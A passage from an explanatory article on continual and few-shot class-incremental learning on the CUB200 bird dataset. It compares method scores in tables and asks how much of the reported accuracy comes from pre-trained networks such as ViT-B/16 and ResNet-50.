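*A Bag of Tricks for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) describes a common baseline that trains the network on the first hundred species, freezes it and then represents each new species by the average of its image features. *Divide and Conquer* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also freezes the main network, but trains a small new layer at each step alongside a frozen copy of the layer from the first step. It replays the stored class averages to limit forgetting of earlier species.

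Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on this version, again with the ImageNet-21K transformer. PriViLege and ASP are designed for few-shot learning.

| Method | First 100 species, at the start (%) | All 200 species, at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2P | 91.50 | 50.04 |
| CODA-Prompt | 91.50 | 53.65 |
| PriViLege | 82.21 | 75.08 |
| ASP | 87.14 | 82.86 |
| DLEPEM | 92.68 | 86.22 |

If the final score is an average over species, a network that kept the first hundred at 91.5% and learned none of the others would end at about 46%. L2P's 50% may mean that it did little more than this, but it could equally mean that it learned more of the others and forgot many of the first hundred. The final score alone isn't enough to tell which.

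DLEPEM's result is about a percentage point below the 87.56% that the same variant reached with all the photographs in ten steps of 20 species. With features this good, five photographs of a species seem to be almost enough to identify it.

### Do these scores measure the method or the pre-training?

Several researchers have objected that such results mostly reflect what the network learned in pre-training. Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, reached 83.70% accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, using class averages of a frozen transformer's features. This beat most of the specialised methods that started from the same network. Pelosin (2022), in *Simpler is Better*, raised the same doubt with a similar baseline. Lee, Zhong and Wang (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual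 Learning?*, found that a method that was weak without pre-training could become the best when every method started from a pre-trained network.

The clearest evidence on CUB200 comes from swapping the network while keeping the method fixed. McDonnell and colleagues did this without training any adapter:

| Frozen network | Class averages (%) | Random projection and $G$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
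| CLIP | 73.7 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.4 | 70.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.6 | 66.7 |

Switching networks changed the class-average score by up to 34 points, while the better classifier added between 4 and 16. The transformer has a particular advantage on this dataset because ImageNet-21K has hundreds of bird categories. *Class Incremental Learning with Self-Supervised Pre-Training and Prototype Learning* (2023) proposes that a network should not be pre-trained on any of the test categories. *CI-CBM* follows a similar rule in its ImageNet tests, where it uses a network pre-trained on photographs of places, but not in its bird tests.

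Pre-training doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. In the 2023 experiments, ordinary fine-tuning and SimpleCIL started from the same transformer, but fine-tuning ended at 14% accuracy and SimpleCIL at 87%, so the 73-point difference came from the method. It is also reasonable to start from a good network when one is freely available.

The method matters more when the pre-training fits the images less well. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models, class averages from the ViT-B/16 scored 37.7% and the full RanPAC method scored 77.5%. Class averages from CLIP scored 85.6% there, but McDonnell and colleagues suspect that CLIP had seen very similar images. SimpleCIL scored 86.73% on the birds but 49.44% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ImageNet-trained networks tend to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues recommend such datasets because the older ones overlap too much with the pre-training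 data. *CLDyB* (2025) builds a changing benchmark that is meant to stay difficult for methods with pre-trained networks.

Freezing works much worse without pre-training. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of a network that is frozen after the first task, and this bound rises as later classes become less like the first ones. Masana and colleagues' frozen network, which had learned only ten classes from scratch, ended at 5.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100. McDonnell and colleagues expect their method to be weaker in networks that start from random weights.

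The objection is largely right about CUB200 scores. Class averages already reach 85% to 87% with the usual transformer, and fine-tuning on all the data at once gives about 90%, so good methods can differ by only a few points. A new method's score means little unless the paper also reports class averages from the same network.

### Comparing these scores with the two halves

Most of these scores come from a stronger network and more changes of task than those of Tadros and colleagues, so the two can't be compared directly. The usual protocol also shuffles the species, so its tasks don't follow the numbered halves. McDonnell and colleagues used 9,430 photographs for training and 2,358 for testing, or about 47 training photographs per species, compared with 30 in the official split. The few-shot scores are even less comparable, because half the species have only five training photographs.

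The number of steps doesn't affect the final classifier in SimpleCIL or in RanPAC without its adapter, so they would score the same in two halves of 100 species as in ten steps of 20, given the same network and photographs. In the ResNet-50 row of the table above, class averages scored 55.4% with no training, about the same as the 54.3% that Tadros and colleagues' networks averaged over the two halves after sleep. The random projection reached 70.9%.

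Even this comparison is rough, because the photographs and the exact ResNet-50 weights differ, and the joint score of 82% in the sleep experiment is unexplained. Computing class averages from that experiment's own features would take minutes and give a direct comparison. It would also show how much of the accuracy on each half could be reached without training a classifier in sequence.
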